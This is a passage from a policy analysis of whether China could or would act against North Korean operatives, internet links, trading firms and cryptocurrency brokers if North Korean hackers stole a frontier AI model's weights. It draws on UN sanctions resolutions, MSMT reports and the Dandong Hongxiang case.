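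The simplest fix would be to name North Korea in the agreement as one of those who must not obtain frontier weights, as the Security Council has named it in sanctions resolutions. Nobody could then argue that it was exempt because it was a state. The two governments' September understanding about Iran would be a precedent.

China would probably refuse an agreement that named North Korea, and could cite its treaty promise not to join measures against that country. Such an agreement would also leave out every other state that might steal a model, and American officials would still have to convince China that North Korea was responsible for a particular theft.

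A second fix would define the offence by what someone did, regardless of who they were. The parties could forbid anyone to copy, hold or pass on a frontier model's weights without permission. Police could then start looking for the file before they knew who had taken it. The article GCSP republished already defines an incident this way. Xiao similarly suggests voluntary "negative lists" of unacceptable activities that use AI for cyberattacks.

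But such a rule would also apply to the two governments that signed it. Both have intelligence agencies that break into foreign computers, and neither would readily give up the option of stealing a rival's model. If they added an exception for acts of state, North Korea could use it too. They could avoid some of this problem by banning only transfers to third parties, which would still allow their own spying. That ban would cover a North Korean sale to criminals, but not North Korea keeping the model for its own hackers.

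The third repair would oblige each party to police its own territory. Resolution 1540 already does this for weapons. It bars every country from supporting non-state actors who seek them. Countries must also pass and enforce laws against those actors and their accomplices, and control exports, financing and brokering. The UN Security Council also asked governments to report within six months on what they had done. An AI version could require each country to punish people who help steal or sell weights, and to make cloud companies check who is renting large servers.

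Chinese experts have proposed parts of this. Zheng credits the nuclear rules with making governments responsible for the institutions, companies and individuals under their jurisdiction, and wants the UN to clarify states' duties over AI in a similar way. In the Tsinghua CISS report, Sun proposes multilateral export controls on powerful models. A country that put model weights on its control list might argue that Resolution 1540 already covered some of them, since the resolution applies to listed technology that could be used to develop the banned weapons.

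China would not have to accuse North Korea of anything under this arrangement, and it would need few new laws. Li lists Chinese laws on cybersecurity, data and biosecurity, and rules issued in 2025 for reporting cybersecurity incidents. But the agreement should refer to "any person" rather than "non-state actor". Otherwise a front company's lawyer could argue that the rule did not apply because the company worked for a state.

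Relying on each country's police would let China decide how hard to look. Resolution 1540 requires "appropriate effective" measures, which leaves governments a good deal of discretion, and China's record on sanctions suggests it would use that discretion. The arrangement also wouldn't cover servers in North Korea. Still, this is probably the change China would be most willing to agree to, and it would apply to the brokers, companies and data centres that China is best placed to control.

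### What the UN cybercrime convention would add

The UN Convention against Cybercrime already defines crimes by conduct and makes each country responsible for punishing them. North Korea's ambassador to Vietnam, Ri Sung Guk, signed it, according to Việt Nam News' *Countries sign the UN Convention against Cybercrime in Hà Nội ceremony*. *United Nations Convention against Cybercrime*, in the Dutch government's treaty database, Verdragenbank, shows that China and Russia signed the same day, 25 October 2025, and does not list the United States or South Korea.

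By October 2026 only Azerbaijan, Qatar and Vietnam had ratified the convention, which needs 40 ratifications to enter into force. North Korea has therefore accepted very few obligations so far. A country that signs a treaty should not defeat the treaty's purpose while deciding whether to ratify, but it does not yet have to carry out the treaty's specific duties.

The *United Nations Convention against Cybercrime* (Council of the EU, 2025) would require each party to criminalize entering a computer system intentionally and without right. That would cover a hacker who broke into an AI laboratory. The convention also covers obtaining passwords to break into a system. An IT worker who got his job under a false name might be a harder case if he copied files that his employer had allowed him to open.

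The convention's article on theft and fraud fits stolen cryptocurrency better than stolen model weights. The offence involves causing someone a "loss of property", and the convention defines property to include virtual assets. Copying weights does not deprive the developer of them, so prosecutors would probably do better to charge the break-in.

China's criminal law already punishes people who break into computers, so ratifying the convention would not give Chinese police much new authority over hackers in China. The convention could make it easier to exchange evidence or extradite suspects, but the United States would have to join before using it for either purpose. The convention also forbids one party to carry out police work on another's territory, so American investigators would still need China's permission to search a Chinese data centre.

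## Could China stop them? Operatives on its soil and North Korea's internet links

China could obstruct North Korea's hackers in two ways. Its police could detain or expel the North Koreans who work at computers in Chinese cities, and its state-owned telecoms company China Unicom could stop carrying North Korea's internet traffic. Cutting off the traffic might take only minutes, but Russia provides a second connection, and operatives who live abroad don't need either one. Expelling people would take months, and some of them could keep working from North Korea. If hackers had just stolen a model's weights, raiding one known address might help more than cutting off the traffic or expelling people.

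### Who works where

After the UN Panel of Experts lost its mandate in 2024, eleven countries set up the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team (MSMT) to keep reporting violations. Its members include the United States, South Korea and Japan, but not China or Russia. MSMT's *The DPRK’s Violation and Evasion of UN Sanctions* (2025) estimates that 1,000 to 1,500 North Korean IT workers, most of those working abroad, were in China early that year.

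| Source of estimate | Date | IT workers abroad | IT workers in North Korea |
|---|---|---|---|
| One MSMT country | 2021 | 3,000 | 1,000 |
| UN Panel of Experts | 2023 | 3,000 to 10,000 | No figure |
| MSMT | Early 2025 | 1,000 to 2,000, including 150 to 300 in Russia | 450 to 1,200 |

Some of the fall may come from stricter counting, since MSMT calls its own figures conservative. But many workers did go home during and after the pandemic, and more of them can now do the job from North Korea. The number in China may have risen since then. Daily NK, a Seoul news site with sources in North Korea and China, cited a single unnamed source in reporting that about 100 IT workers crossed into the border city of Dandong one August, apparently in 2025, to set up a new base.

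Many of the known teams are in Dandong, Shenyang and Dalian, in China's Liaoning province. They belong to North Korean ministries and party offices but operate as ordinary companies. One of them, Kyonghung Information Technology, had 15 people living in the dormitory of a Chinese citizen's clothing factory near Dandong. According to MSMT, they worked for Office 39, a party body that raises money for North Korea's leaders, and their director had ties to the Reconnaissance General Bureau. The team built gambling websites for about $5,000 each plus a monthly fee, and also sold customers' personal data. To find clients, they pasted their own photographs onto pictures of Chinese identity cards.

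Another company, Korea Mangyongdae Computer Technology, has staff in Dandong and Shenyang and belongs to the ministry that runs North Korea's nuclear weapons programme. In late 2023 some of its workers fraudulently got jobs with a regional hospital network in China, which put Chinese patients' data at risk.

The evidence from Dalian came partly from outside government. Analysts at 38 North found a misconfigured North Korean cloud server and could read its files. North Korean animators had used it to work on projects for companies including HBO Max and Amazon, which did not know who the animators were. The files led to a studio in Dalian called Shepherd Boy Animation, and an MSMT country then located its offices. The studio's workers had been in contact with known North Korean hackers and relied on many of the same helpers.

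Some operatives have worked from hotels. Defectors and security researchers long described the Chilbosan Hotel in Shenyang, which North Korea partly owned, as a base for hackers. It closed in January 2018, when China was shutting down joint ventures with North Korea to comply with UN sanctions. Closing a hotel does little to stop people who need only a room and an internet connection, and the teams that MSMT described years later were still in Shenyang.

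Hackers are more likely than IT workers to steal a model, but there is less public evidence about where they are based. TraderTraitor, which the FBI blames for the Binance theft, is part of the Reconnaissance General Bureau's 110 Research Institute. MSMT does not place the group in China. US prosecutors have placed other hackers there, including Park Jin Hyok, whom they charged in 2018 over the attack on Sony Pictures. Park worked in Dalian for Chosun Expo, one of the bureau's front companies, before returning to North Korea. In January 2025, prosecutors also indicted two IT workers who were living in China.

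China therefore has within reach more than 1,000 people who might help with a theft, for instance by getting a job at one of a laboratory's suppliers, but perhaps only a few of those who would carry it out.

### The December 2019 deadline

Security Council Resolution 2397 gave every country two years to send home all North Koreans earning an income there. Korea Daily's *North Korea dispatches 500 workers to China for first time since pandemic* gives the deadline as 22 December 2019. The rule covers factory workers and waitresses as well as programmers.

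China did not meet the deadline. It told the UN in March 2019 that it had sent home more than half of these workers the previous year, but gave no total. The Week's *North Korea's stranded migrant workers* points out that North Korea closed its borders because of the pandemic only a month after the deadline, stranding tens of thousands of its workers abroad. The closure explains why few left over the next three years, but not why so many were still in China when it began.

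Since the border reopened, China has sent some workers home and let others in. MSMT's *The DPRK's Use of Overseas Labour to Violate and Evade UN Sanctions* (2026) estimates that between 10,000 and 20,000 went home from 2023 to 2025, and that about 10,000 new ones arrived between January 2025 and January 2026. Between 20,000 and 70,000 North Korean labourers of all kinds now work in China, and MSMT expects the number to grow. Daily NK reported that hundreds a day were entering through Dandong in April 2026, again citing one unnamed source.

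The new arrivals did not have formal labour visas, according to the same report. That would let China say it had not issued the work permits that an earlier resolution forbids. But Resolution 2397 applies to any North Korean who earns an income, whatever visa they hold. Russia uses a similar method. Its government created a student visa scheme to disguise North Korean labourers, MSMT found.

In July 2024, reports appeared that China had demanded that all North Korean workers go home, many of whose visas had expired while the border was closed. China denied this, according to Asia Business Daily's *China dismisses allegations of demanding all North Korean workers' return as "fiction"*. China may have been objecting to details of the reports, but the denial was odd because the resolution obliged it to send all of the workers home.

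### Does China protect them or put up with them?

Nobody seriously doubts that North Korean IT workers live in China, but most of the detailed evidence comes from governments hostile to North Korea. Much of MSMT's reporting on China relies on information from an unnamed member country, which outsiders can't check. However, 38 North's *Assessing the MSMT’s DPRK IT Worker Threat Report* (2025) describes the report as one of the most comprehensive accounts of North Korea's cyber activities, and notes that it also draws on private companies and public sources. North Korea rejects MSMT's work altogether, and *North Korea denounces MSMT as ‘ghost group’ over its overseas labor findings* (Hou, 2026) quotes its reaction to the report on labourers.

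China has found it harder to claim ignorance since 2024, when an MSMT country told it about four teams of IT workers. They included Korea Mangyongdae, a company in Shenyang and the animation studio in Dalian. China gave no sign that it had acted on the information. Chinese law also requires foreigners to register their address with the police, so officers near Dandong should have known that 15 North Koreans were living in a factory dormitory, even if the officers did not know what the group was doing there.

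But China may have acted without telling anyone. MSMT also reports that throughout 2024 China sent home groups of up to a few hundred North Korean workers, including IT workers, to reduce their number. Some may have belonged to the teams that the MSMT country had named. The expulsions may equally have been unrelated to the tip, since most of the workers sent home were probably ordinary labourers.

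There is little evidence that China directs the IT workers. Chinese people sent instructions and comments to the animators in Dalian, but these were about animation and more likely came from clients or middlemen than from officials. Other workers deceived a Chinese hospital network and copied Chinese citizens' identity cards. A Chinese intelligence operation would have had easier ways to get what these workers obtained.

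Chinese police have acted against a North Korean who appeared to threaten China itself. In March 2025, according to a report that MSMT cites, they arrested a North Korean IT worker for allegedly stealing information about Chinese military technology. This is only one arrest, but it shows that police can find, and are willing to detain, a North Korean they suspect of stealing secrets, despite the alliance. They might be less interested in someone who had stolen an American AI model, because it would not be a Chinese secret.

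US officials have gone further, criticising China and Russia for protecting North Korea and providing havens for its money, according to The Record. The evidence supports a weaker claim, that Chinese authorities know about some of these teams and mostly leave them alone as long as their victims are foreign. It does not show whether leaders in Beijing decided on this or local officials saw no reason to interfere with teams that were paying rent.

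American policy towards China on this subject is not entirely consistent either. In October 2026 the US Treasury sanctioned eight North Koreans and two Russians for their part in the IT worker schemes (Sokolin 2026, *US sanctions 10 North Korean and Russian nationals*). The Treasury may have had no evidence against Chinese citizens, or it may have preferred not to name any because Trump and Xi were due to meet in Shenzhen three weeks later.

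### What expelling them would achieve

Resolution 2270, which the Security Council adopted in 2016, already requires countries to expel anyone who works for the Reconnaissance General Bureau, so China would not need a new agreement to expel the bureau's agents.

China also has the means to stop North Korean operatives on its soil. Korea Daily's *China expels North Korean workers despite signs of improving relations* describes a September 2024 case in which the authorities found one North Korean wandering around Dandong without permission and expelled every North Korean at his factory. American authorities have a much harder task, because they can only indict people whom Chinese police could reach in person. *US announces sweeping crackdown on North Koreans working for American IT firms* (Reddy, 2026) reports that in October 2026 prosecutors charged 14 people with helping North Korean IT workers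 get jobs and seized 187 devices, but the operation led to only two arrests.

Expulsions would cost North Korea some money, but not enough to change its plans. MSMT estimates that North Korean IT workers worldwide earned between $350 million and $800 million in 2024. Even the higher figure is about an eighth of what the hackers took from Binance in one evening. Expelled workers might also earn about as much working from North Korea as they had in China. But their internet connections would be less reliable, and they would depend more on foreign helpers to get them jobs and pass on their pay, which would give police more chances to interrupt the scheme.

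North Korea seems to be preparing for China to expel its IT workers. The Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team published satellite images of buildings in Sinuiju, Rason and Pyongyang where it thinks IT workers are based. Sinuiju is across the river from the Chinese city of Dandong, so a team expelled from Dandong might move only a few kilometres.

After a theft of weights, expelling North Korean operatives immediately could make matters worse. The people who knew where the copies were would go home, beyond the reach of foreign investigators, and might take a copy with them. China would do better to detain them, seize their computers and question them before expelling them. Resolution 2270 provides for expulsion and does not mention interrogation, so Chinese officials could comply quickly and still lose the best chance of finding the copies.

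Expelling the North Korean programmers would do China fairly little harm. Some Chinese landlords and middlemen would lose income, and North Korea would complain, but it has accepted the return of thousands of other workers without any visible breach between the two countries. Sending all the labourers home would hurt China more, because many Chinese factories rely on them. North Korea would also lose part of the $450 million to $800 million that its overseas labourers earned for it in 2025. China could spare the factories by expelling only the programmers, and the fact that it hasn't suggests that it sees little benefit in doing so.

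### The Chinese and Russian connections

Most North Koreans can use only a domestic network that is cut off from the internet. Trend Micro, a security company, counts 1,024 North Korean internet addresses, plus another 256 that North Korea uses but that belong to China Unicom. A single university elsewhere may have more. Several computers can share an address, so North Korea has more internet users than addresses.

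Network operators announce to neighbouring networks which addresses they can reach, and routers use these announcements to direct data across the internet. North Korea has one internet provider, Star JV, and China Unicom announces to the rest of the world that it can deliver data to Star JV's addresses. If China Unicom withdrew that announcement, the data would need another route, and without one it would not arrive.

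38 North's *Russia Provides New Internet Connection to North Korea* (2017) explains that all of North Korea's internet traffic had previously passed through a China Unicom link in operation since 2010. CircleID (2017) quotes the network analyst Doug Madory, who says that the country relied on this link almost exclusively, with one partial exception. On 1 October 2017, the Russian state-owned company TransTeleCom began to announce its own route to North Korea.

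The timing suggests why North Korea wanted a second connection. According to Axios (2017), the United States had just finished a denial-of-service operation against North Korea's state hackers, flooding their connections with so much traffic that they could not use them. Washington was also pressing China to end business with North Korea. In The Register's *Russian telco backs up North Korea's sole Internet link* (2017), Madory and fellow analyst Martyn Williams guessed that North Korea had become wary of the leverage China had as its only link. Security experts quoted in *North Korea gets second web connection via Russian firm* (2017) thought the Russian line would undermine American efforts to isolate the country.

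China's leverage has probably shrunk further since. At first TransTeleCom carried traffic for only one block of 256 addresses. In September 2019 Recorded Future saw a second block move entirely from China Unicom to TransTeleCom. MSMT later traced devices from the 722 Liaison Office, a unit of the Reconnaissance General Bureau that does hacking and freelance programming, to addresses in the first block. If the routes have not changed, the unit could keep working through Russia even if China Unicom cut its link.

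MSMT also connected the same unit with a range of 256 IP addresses that China Unicom has lent to North Korea. China Unicom could take those back without affecting the rest of North Korea's traffic. This would be much milder than cutting the link, and China could describe it as routine maintenance.

In a later failure, North Korean websites disappeared when the Russian routes went down, even though the Chinese ones stayed up, according to NK News' *North Korea could cut itself off from global internet*. The websites might have come to depend on Russia, in which case China could no longer take them offline by itself. But the researcher Junade Ali thought a power shortage was more likely. In June 2025 the country dropped off the internet again. Because both the Russian and Chinese routes failed, researchers quoted in The Star's *Experts* (2025) suspected a fault inside North Korea.

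MSMT reports that China Unicom, TransTeleCom and a Hong Kong provider called Cenbong have meanwhile worked to improve North Korea's internet service. It links this work to North Korea's plan to keep more IT workers at home, and also notes that a 2016 resolution requires countries to suspend most scientific and technical cooperation with North Korea. Ordinary commercial reasons are a simpler explanation for the work, though a government that intended to use the connection as a threat might well want North Korea to depend on it more.

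### The outages of 2014 and 2022

The United States has asked China for this kind of help before. In December 2014, after the FBI blamed North Korea for the attack on Sony Pictures, The New York Times reported that the Obama administration had asked China to help block North Korea's ability to carry out cyberattacks. At the time, China Unicom provided North Korea's only regular internet route, so China had far more control over the traffic than it does now. China did not publicly agree to the request.

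On 22 December, a few days later, North Korea lost its internet connection for more than nine hours. The cause is still uncertain. North Korea Tech's *North Korea gets a new Internet link from Russia* describes the country as extremely vulnerable to denial-of-service attacks because it relied on a single Chinese link. Almost anyone who hired enough computers could have flooded so small a network, including amateurs angry about Sony. Michael McCaul, then chair of the US House homeland security committee, said in March 2015 that the outage had been an American response, but the administration never confirmed it. China could also have cut the link, though no public evidence shows that it did.

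During the outages of January 2022, NK News found that crucial servers inside North Korea had been unreachable for several hours on a Friday and again over the weekend. Ali suspected a denial-of-service attack. Wired then reported that an American security researcher, who later identified himself as Alejandro Caceres, had caused the outages alone from his home. North Korean hackers had tried to steal his work a year earlier, and he was annoyed that the US government had not responded.

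One man at home could therefore do for a few hours roughly what Washington had once asked China to do. China could cut its connection to North Korea for much longer, and would not need to find a weakness in North Korea's servers. But the 2022 outages did not noticeably hold back North Korea's hackers, who stole over $600 million in cryptocurrency from the company behind the game Axie Infinity about two months later, in March 2022. Those outages were brief, so a long one might still hinder them.

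### Would cutting the links stop the hacking?

A complete and lasting internet cut would seriously inconvenience hackers who work in North Korea. They usually reach their victims through rented servers in other countries, but they still need a connection to send those servers instructions. Instructions take very little data, so a slow or unreliable line would be enough. To cut North Korea off, China and Russia would both have to close their links, and even then it might use a satellite service or Chinese mobile networks, whose signals reach across the border.

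Cutting North Korea's internet links would hardly affect operatives who live in China, because they use Chinese internet connections. They might have trouble reporting to their managers in Pyongyang, but they could keep applying for jobs and copying files. The same applies to operatives in Russia and Laos.

North Korea could also send its hackers abroad if it knew it was about to lose internet access. The trip from Sinuiju to Dandong is short, and China has been letting in thousands of other North Korean workers. So China would need to control the border and cut the link at the same time. If China expelled the North Korean IT workers on its soil, more of North Korea's operatives would depend on the country's two internet connections, and cutting the link would hurt North Korea more than it would today.

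Cutting North Korea's internet links would be harder for China politically than technically. Only a small elite in North Korea uses the internet, but it includes officials China has to deal with, and foreign embassies and companies need the internet too. Kim Jong Un would see a cut as a hostile act and could cite the treaty in which China promised not to join measures against his country. He would probably move the rest of the traffic to Russia and keep it there, so China would lose this leverage after using it once.

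China would also lose a useful source of intelligence. Chinese security agencies can probably watch traffic that passes through a Chinese state company, at least to see which foreign computers North Koreans contact and how much data they exchange. If all North Korean traffic went through Russia, they would see much less.

### The first hours and the following months

If a laboratory discovers that someone copied its weights overnight, the file might not have reached North Korea or China yet. Hackers usually move stolen data to a rented server first, and MSMT notes that North Korea has used servers in the Netherlands for hacking and laundering. The US government might therefore do better to contact the Dutch police before contacting Beijing.

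China would matter in those first hours if the thieves were relaying the file to North Korea through China Unicom. At 100 megabits per second, a two-terabyte model would take about 44 hours to arrive, so if China cut the link within the first 20 hours, North Korea would have less than half of it. A transfer that large into a network of about 1,300 addresses should be easy to spot. But the thieves would still have the whole file on the foreign server and could try again through Russia. They could also copy it onto a memory card the size of a fingernail and have someone carry it across the bridge from Dandong, where customs officers would be unlikely to find it.

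China Unicom's records might be more useful than cutting North Korea's internet link. If they showed which foreign server North Korean computers had been contacting, police in the server's country could seize it before anyone had copied its contents. Cutting the link too early would warn the thieves that someone had noticed. China could also share the records more quietly than it could cut the link, although sharing them would reveal to the United States how closely China watches an ally.

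A raid could help just as quickly if someone in China had the file. Chinese police can normally search an apartment in Shenyang without negotiating with anyone, and the arrest in March 2025 suggests they can find a particular North Korean when they want to. But they would need a current address. The details that foreign governments gave China in 2024 may be out of date, since IT teams move between cities and countries, and an American agency might hesitate to reveal how it had found a new one.

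If the thieves had put the file on a server in a Chinese data centre, police could seize the server too. The data centre's operators could probably switch it off within minutes of an order, but finding out which customer was a North Korean front would take longer, and the thieves might have moved the file by then.

Expelling IT workers, refusing new visas and closing front companies would make it harder for North Korea to rent computers in China, place people inside foreign companies and prepare another theft. These measures would take months to have an effect, and they would not remove a model that North Korea already had. They would also have to last to have much effect, and China's sanctions record is weakest on that point, since it has admitted about 10,000 new labourers after sending a similar or larger number home.

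Russia could also take in many of the programmers China expelled. MSMT reported that Russia might accept between 350 and 1,800 North Korean IT workers in 2025. At the upper end of that range, it could employ every programmer China expelled.

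## Has China punished those who serve North Korea? Dandong Hongxiang and the cryptocurrency brokers

China's best-documented case against people who served North Korea began in 2016, when police investigated a trading company called Dandong Hongxiang after American officials gave them evidence against it. Nobody outside China seems to know whether anyone went to prison. The United States has also named several Chinese brokers who it says laundered cryptocurrency for North Korean hackers, and China does not appear to have announced convicting any of them. If the hackers stole a model's weights, they would probably want similar helpers to rent servers or find buyers, and those helpers could reasonably expect similar treatment.

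### A trading company on the border

Ma Xiaohong began buying scrap metal from North Korea in 1996, aged 24, and founded Dandong Hongxiang in 2000. Myers (2018) reported in The New York Times that by 2010 her companies handled a fifth of the trade between China and North Korea. She received a stake in a North Korean gold mine in exchange for 80 lorries. The city of Dandong named her one of its ten outstanding women, and in 2013 she became a delegate to the provincial People's Congress.

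The American case against her was about payments and, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Four Chinese Nationals and China-Based Company Charged with Using Front Companies*, began with Korea Kwangson Banking Corporation (KKBC), a North Korean bank. The U.S. Treasury sanctioned KKBC in August 2009 for serving two companies tied to North Korea's main arms dealer. American banks then had to block any dollar payment involving KKBC, and most international dollar payments pass through an American bank.

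Prosecutors said Ma and three executives got round this by setting up front companies in places such as the British Virgin Islands, the Seychelles and Hong Kong, and opening accounts for them at Chinese banks. KKBC financed or guaranteed a sale to North Korea, a front company made the payment, and the American bank saw only the front company's name. In the criminal complaint, the U.S. Department of Justice (2016) cited a $6.85 million sugar contract as an example. Although sugar is harmless, hiding KKBC's role in the sale was an offence under American law.

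Two research groups, C4ADS in Washington and the Asan Institute in Seoul, had meanwhile been studying the company using business registers, customs records and ship-tracking data. C4ADS's *In China's Shadow* (2016) describes more than $500 million of trade with North Korea over five years and a fleet of ten ships, several of which seemed to be carrying coal. In September 2015 the company sent North Korea two shipments of aluminium oxide worth $253,219. Aluminium oxide can protect uranium centrifuges from corrosion but also has many ordinary industrial uses. C4ADS could not identify who received the shipments.

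The company also owned 30% of the Chilbosan Hotel in Shenyang, the alleged base of North Korea's hackers. C4ADS found an email relay service registered at the hotel's address, which North Korean organisations, some of them under sanctions, used to exchange messages with the outside world. This shows how a Chinese trading company could end up providing hackers with rooms and an internet connection, though it does not prove that Ma knew about any hacking.

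### Who moved first

China and the United States both acted against Hongxiang within a few weeks in 2016:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 3 August | A US judge signs a sealed criminal complaint against the company, Ma and three executives |
| By mid-September | US Justice Department officials visit Beijing twice to warn about the company |
| Mid-September | Police in Liaoning province announce an investigation into "serious economic crimes" |
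| About 20 September | C4ADS and the Asan Institute publish their report |
| 26 September | The US unseals the charges, sanctions the defendants and seeks the money in 25 Chinese bank accounts |
| 27 September | China's foreign ministry objects to the American charges |

An unnamed American official, quoted in the Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *China announces inquiry into company trading with North Korea*, said the two visits had compelled the Chinese police to act. The official had an interest in claiming the credit, but the dates are consistent with the claim. Anthony Ruggiero, a former US Treasury official, told Kaiman and Demick (2017) that China had acted "only after the United States issued sanctions". The police actually announced their investigation after the warnings but before the sanctions.

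China may also have had domestic reasons for acting against Hongxiang. In June the commerce ministry still trusted the company enough to license it to import oil products. In September Ma was among 452 delegates who lost their seats in the provincial People's Congress because they had won them through bribery. She may have lost her political protection around the time the Americans arrived, which would have made her an easier target than most.

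Cheng Xiaohe, a North Korea specialist at Renmin University in Beijing, said at the time that "if the United States makes concrete allegations, China has to oblige". He thought the Chinese government might make an example of one relatively small company to warn larger ones, such as banks, but he did not expect a general inquiry into trade with North Korea. If North Korea stole model weights, his view would be a reason to give China names and bank accounts rather than a general complaint about North Korea.

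Even so, about six weeks passed between the sealed complaint and the police announcement. That delay matters little for a company that had been trading for 16 years, but a thief could copy a stolen model to several countries in that time.

### The fate of Ma Xiaohong

Some early reports suggested a serious investigation. Katzeff Silberstein, citing a single unnamed source, reports that police in Shenyang had arrested Ma in September 2016 on suspicion of smuggling banned military goods. Fortune (2016) cites a South Korean newspaper's report that China was also investigating a senior KKBC official in Dandong. According to Daily NK's *China denies exit to N. Korean trading company representatives amid Hongxiang investigation*, the Chinese authorities stopped some North Korean traders from leaving the country. If that is right, China was prepared to keep North Koreans in the country while it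 investigated, which it would also need to do after a theft of model weights.

Fifteen months later, Myers could not find out where Ma was or whether police had ever formally arrested her. A company she had chaired said in November 2016 that it could not contact her. Workers at one of her businesses told reporters that her husband was running it and that she was under arrest. Chinese state media had published articles about the case, but censors later removed some of them.

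The authorities had damaged Ma's business. They froze her shares in the main company, whose headquarters closed in spring 2017. They also froze the three executives' shares but later unfroze them, which suggests that the executives no longer faced charges. Other parts of the group carried on. A transport subsidiary kept its office overlooking the bridge to North Korea, and a North Korean restaurant was still open in late December 2017. C4ADS counted 43 entities in Ma's network at the end of 2016, after the American charges.

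In January 2018, in its first statement on the case in a year, the Chinese government said that Ma and others were still under investigation for economic crimes. It said investigators had "not yet found evidence" that she or her company was directly involved in developing North Korea's nuclear missiles. The denial was narrow, because a trader can supply useful materials without being directly involved in building a weapon, and it did not address the American accusation that she had hidden a North Korean bank's role in her payments.

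A US grand jury indicted Ma and the three executives in July 2019. Taipei Times (2019) reports that none of them was in American custody and that officials believed they were living in China. Chinese law forbids extraditing Chinese citizens, so only a Chinese court can imprison them unless they travel abroad. No trial seems to have been reported.

### A small bank and a large cut in trade

In June 2017 the US Treasury's financial crimes office, FinCEN, proposed cutting the Bank of Dandong off from the American financial system for handling illicit North Korean business. It used Section 311 of the Patriot Act, which lets the Treasury bar American banks from holding accounts for a foreign bank it considers a serious money-laundering risk. NK News reports that the Treasury later made the measure final. It did so that November.

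Such a measure can badly harm a small bank. When the Treasury proposed one against Banco Delta Asia in Macau in 2005, customers withdrew about a third of their deposits within six days. But the Bank of Dandong was only a small part of the problem. A FinCEN advisory (2017) said the Treasury believed that recently sanctioned North Korean banks and front companies kept their accounts mainly at major Chinese financial institutions. The United States did not cut off any of China's largest banks, probably because it feared damaging its own economy. American enforcement was selective too, and Chinese bankers could conclude that large banks were fairly safe.

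Meanwhile, China was reducing its trade with North Korea. Its earlier enforcement had been weak, and North Korea's coal sales had fallen by only about 12% in the months after the UN restricted them in March 2016. In February 2017 China suspended coal imports for the rest of the year, and it banned other goods as the UN tightened sanctions. Chinese customs recorded about $1.7 billion of imports from North Korea in 2017, a third less than the year before, and only about $210 million in 2018. China's exports to North Korea fell later, from $3.3 billion in 2017 to $2.2 billion in 2018.

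The cuts also hurt China, where Myers found that they had distressed traders and pushed the border region into recession. They were incomplete, since the UN reported that North Korea had still sold $270 million of prohibited goods in the six months to August 2017. But a fall of almost 90% in a year would be hard to explain if the cuts had been made only on paper.

China began to relax its enforcement in 2018, after Kim Jong Un visited Xi in Beijing that March and relations improved. By autumn, North Korean workers had returned to Chinese border cities and tourism had picked up. Customs figures show little of the trade that looser enforcement allowed, because smugglers do not declare their cargo. The UN panel later reported that North Korea had exported about $370 million of coal in the first eight months of 2019, much of it on Chinese barges. That was more than Chinese customs had recorded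 for all imports from North Korea in 2018.

China's behaviour in 2017 and 2018 suggests that it can enforce a rule at its border when its leaders want it to, but that enforcement may not outlast the political circumstances that led to it.

### From stolen coins to cash

North Korea's hackers also depend on Chinese helpers, but these are harder to find than a trading company with ships and an office. Anyone can see the stolen coins on a public ledger, and the hackers first exchange them through automated services that do not require identification. After the Binance theft, the FBI saw them converting most of the money into ether, the currency of the Ethereum network. The companies that issue some digital tokens can freeze them, but no company can freeze ether.

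The hackers or their partners then split the money among many wallets and move it between blockchains, so investigators have to follow several ledgers at once. Greig reports that by early November the Binance money had passed through about 12,000 wallets on 11 blockchains, in about 40,000 transactions. Elliptic, a company that traces cryptocurrency, found that the launderers were moving money to a new wallet every 25 seconds. A wallet that looks clean when an exchange checks it in the morning could receive stolen money that afternoon.

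Eventually someone has to pay for the coins in ordinary money, usually an over-the-counter trader who buys cryptocurrency directly from the seller, often at a discount. China has many of these traders, partly because it limits its citizens to buying the equivalent of $50,000 in foreign currency a year. A trader can take yuan from a Chinese customer who wants money abroad, use it to pay for North Korea's coins, and give the customer the coins. The customer then sells them in another country. No money needs to cross the border through a bank, and the customer may not know who stole the coins.

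According to Michael Barnhart, a researcher at the security company DTEX, TraderTraitor hands stolen money to Chinese launderers unusually quickly, in return for a lump sum or a percentage. The launderers then bear the loss if an exchange freezes the coins. He says Chinese launderers are moving the Binance money, although some people watching it think they are seeing North Korea.

If Barnhart is right, pressure on the launderers would reduce North Korea's income even without any action against North Koreans themselves. A launderer who expected exchanges to freeze 40% of the coins would pay less than 60 cents per dollar, to leave room for a profit. If Chinese police also started arresting launderers, those still operating would presumably want a larger discount. If Barnhart is right, the earlier estimate of about $3.5 billion left after the freezes may also differ from what North Korea received.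 The launderers might have paid it less, or they might have paid before the freezes and taken much of the loss themselves.

### The brokers the United States has named

The first prominent case, against Tian Yinyin and Li Jiadong, stemmed from the theft of nearly $250 million from an exchange in 2018 (Setzer, *Chinese Nationals Indicted in Alleged North Korean Cryptocurrency Hack*, 2020). In March 2020, the U.S. Department of Justice charged the two men with laundering more than $100 million for North Korean actors. The U.S. Department of the Treasury announced sanctions against them the same day (*Treasury Sanctions Individuals Laundering Cryptocurrency for Lazarus Group*, 2020).

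Tian and Li charged a fee and converted about $34 million into yuan through bank accounts, according to The Next Web's *US charges Chinese pair for laundering $100M in stolen crypto* (2020). Tian also converted about $1.4 million in bitcoin into Apple iTunes gift cards. The yuan must have looked more ordinary to a bank than the gift cards would have, since traders receive money from many customers.

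The Foundation for Defense of Democracies (2020), a US think tank that favours strong pressure on North Korea, noted that ten Chinese banks were involved. It called the case another example of China's failure to enforce sanctions and thought the banks probably missed the transfers because of political guidance. The evidence doesn't establish such guidance, since large banks in many countries miss transfers of this size without any instruction from their governments, and the $34 million averages $3.4 million per bank.

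In April 2023 the Treasury sanctioned Wu Huihui, a trader in China who it said had converted stolen cryptocurrency for Lazarus, and Cheng Hung Man, a trader in Hong Kong who had worked with him. It also sanctioned Sim Hyon Sop, who represented KKBC, the North Korean bank that Hongxiang had served. NK News reports a UN finding that Sim, working from China, had allegedly received more than $24 million in laundered digital assets. By then, UN resolutions had for several years required countries to expel representatives of North Korean banks. KKBC apparently still had a representative in China years after American prosecutors had explained to Chinese officials how the bank worked there.

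Some Chinese brokers work outside China. Radio Free Asia's *US sanctions 2 Chinese nationals over money laundering to support North Korea* (2024) reports that Lu Huaying and Zhang Jian used a front company in the United Arab Emirates to launder millions of dollars for North Korea. Chinese police could not arrest them in the Emirates themselves, but China could ask the Emirates to hand them over.

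China does not seem to have announced an arrest or conviction of any of these people, or of anyone else for laundering money that North Korean hackers stole. But since the 2021 ban on cryptocurrency trading, Chinese police have pursued many traders for exchanging currency illegally or hiding the proceeds of fraud. A broker who had worked for North Korea could be in prison for one of these offences without any public mention of North Korea, and Chinese officials might even prefer not to publicize the connection.

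### Huione and the scammers' money

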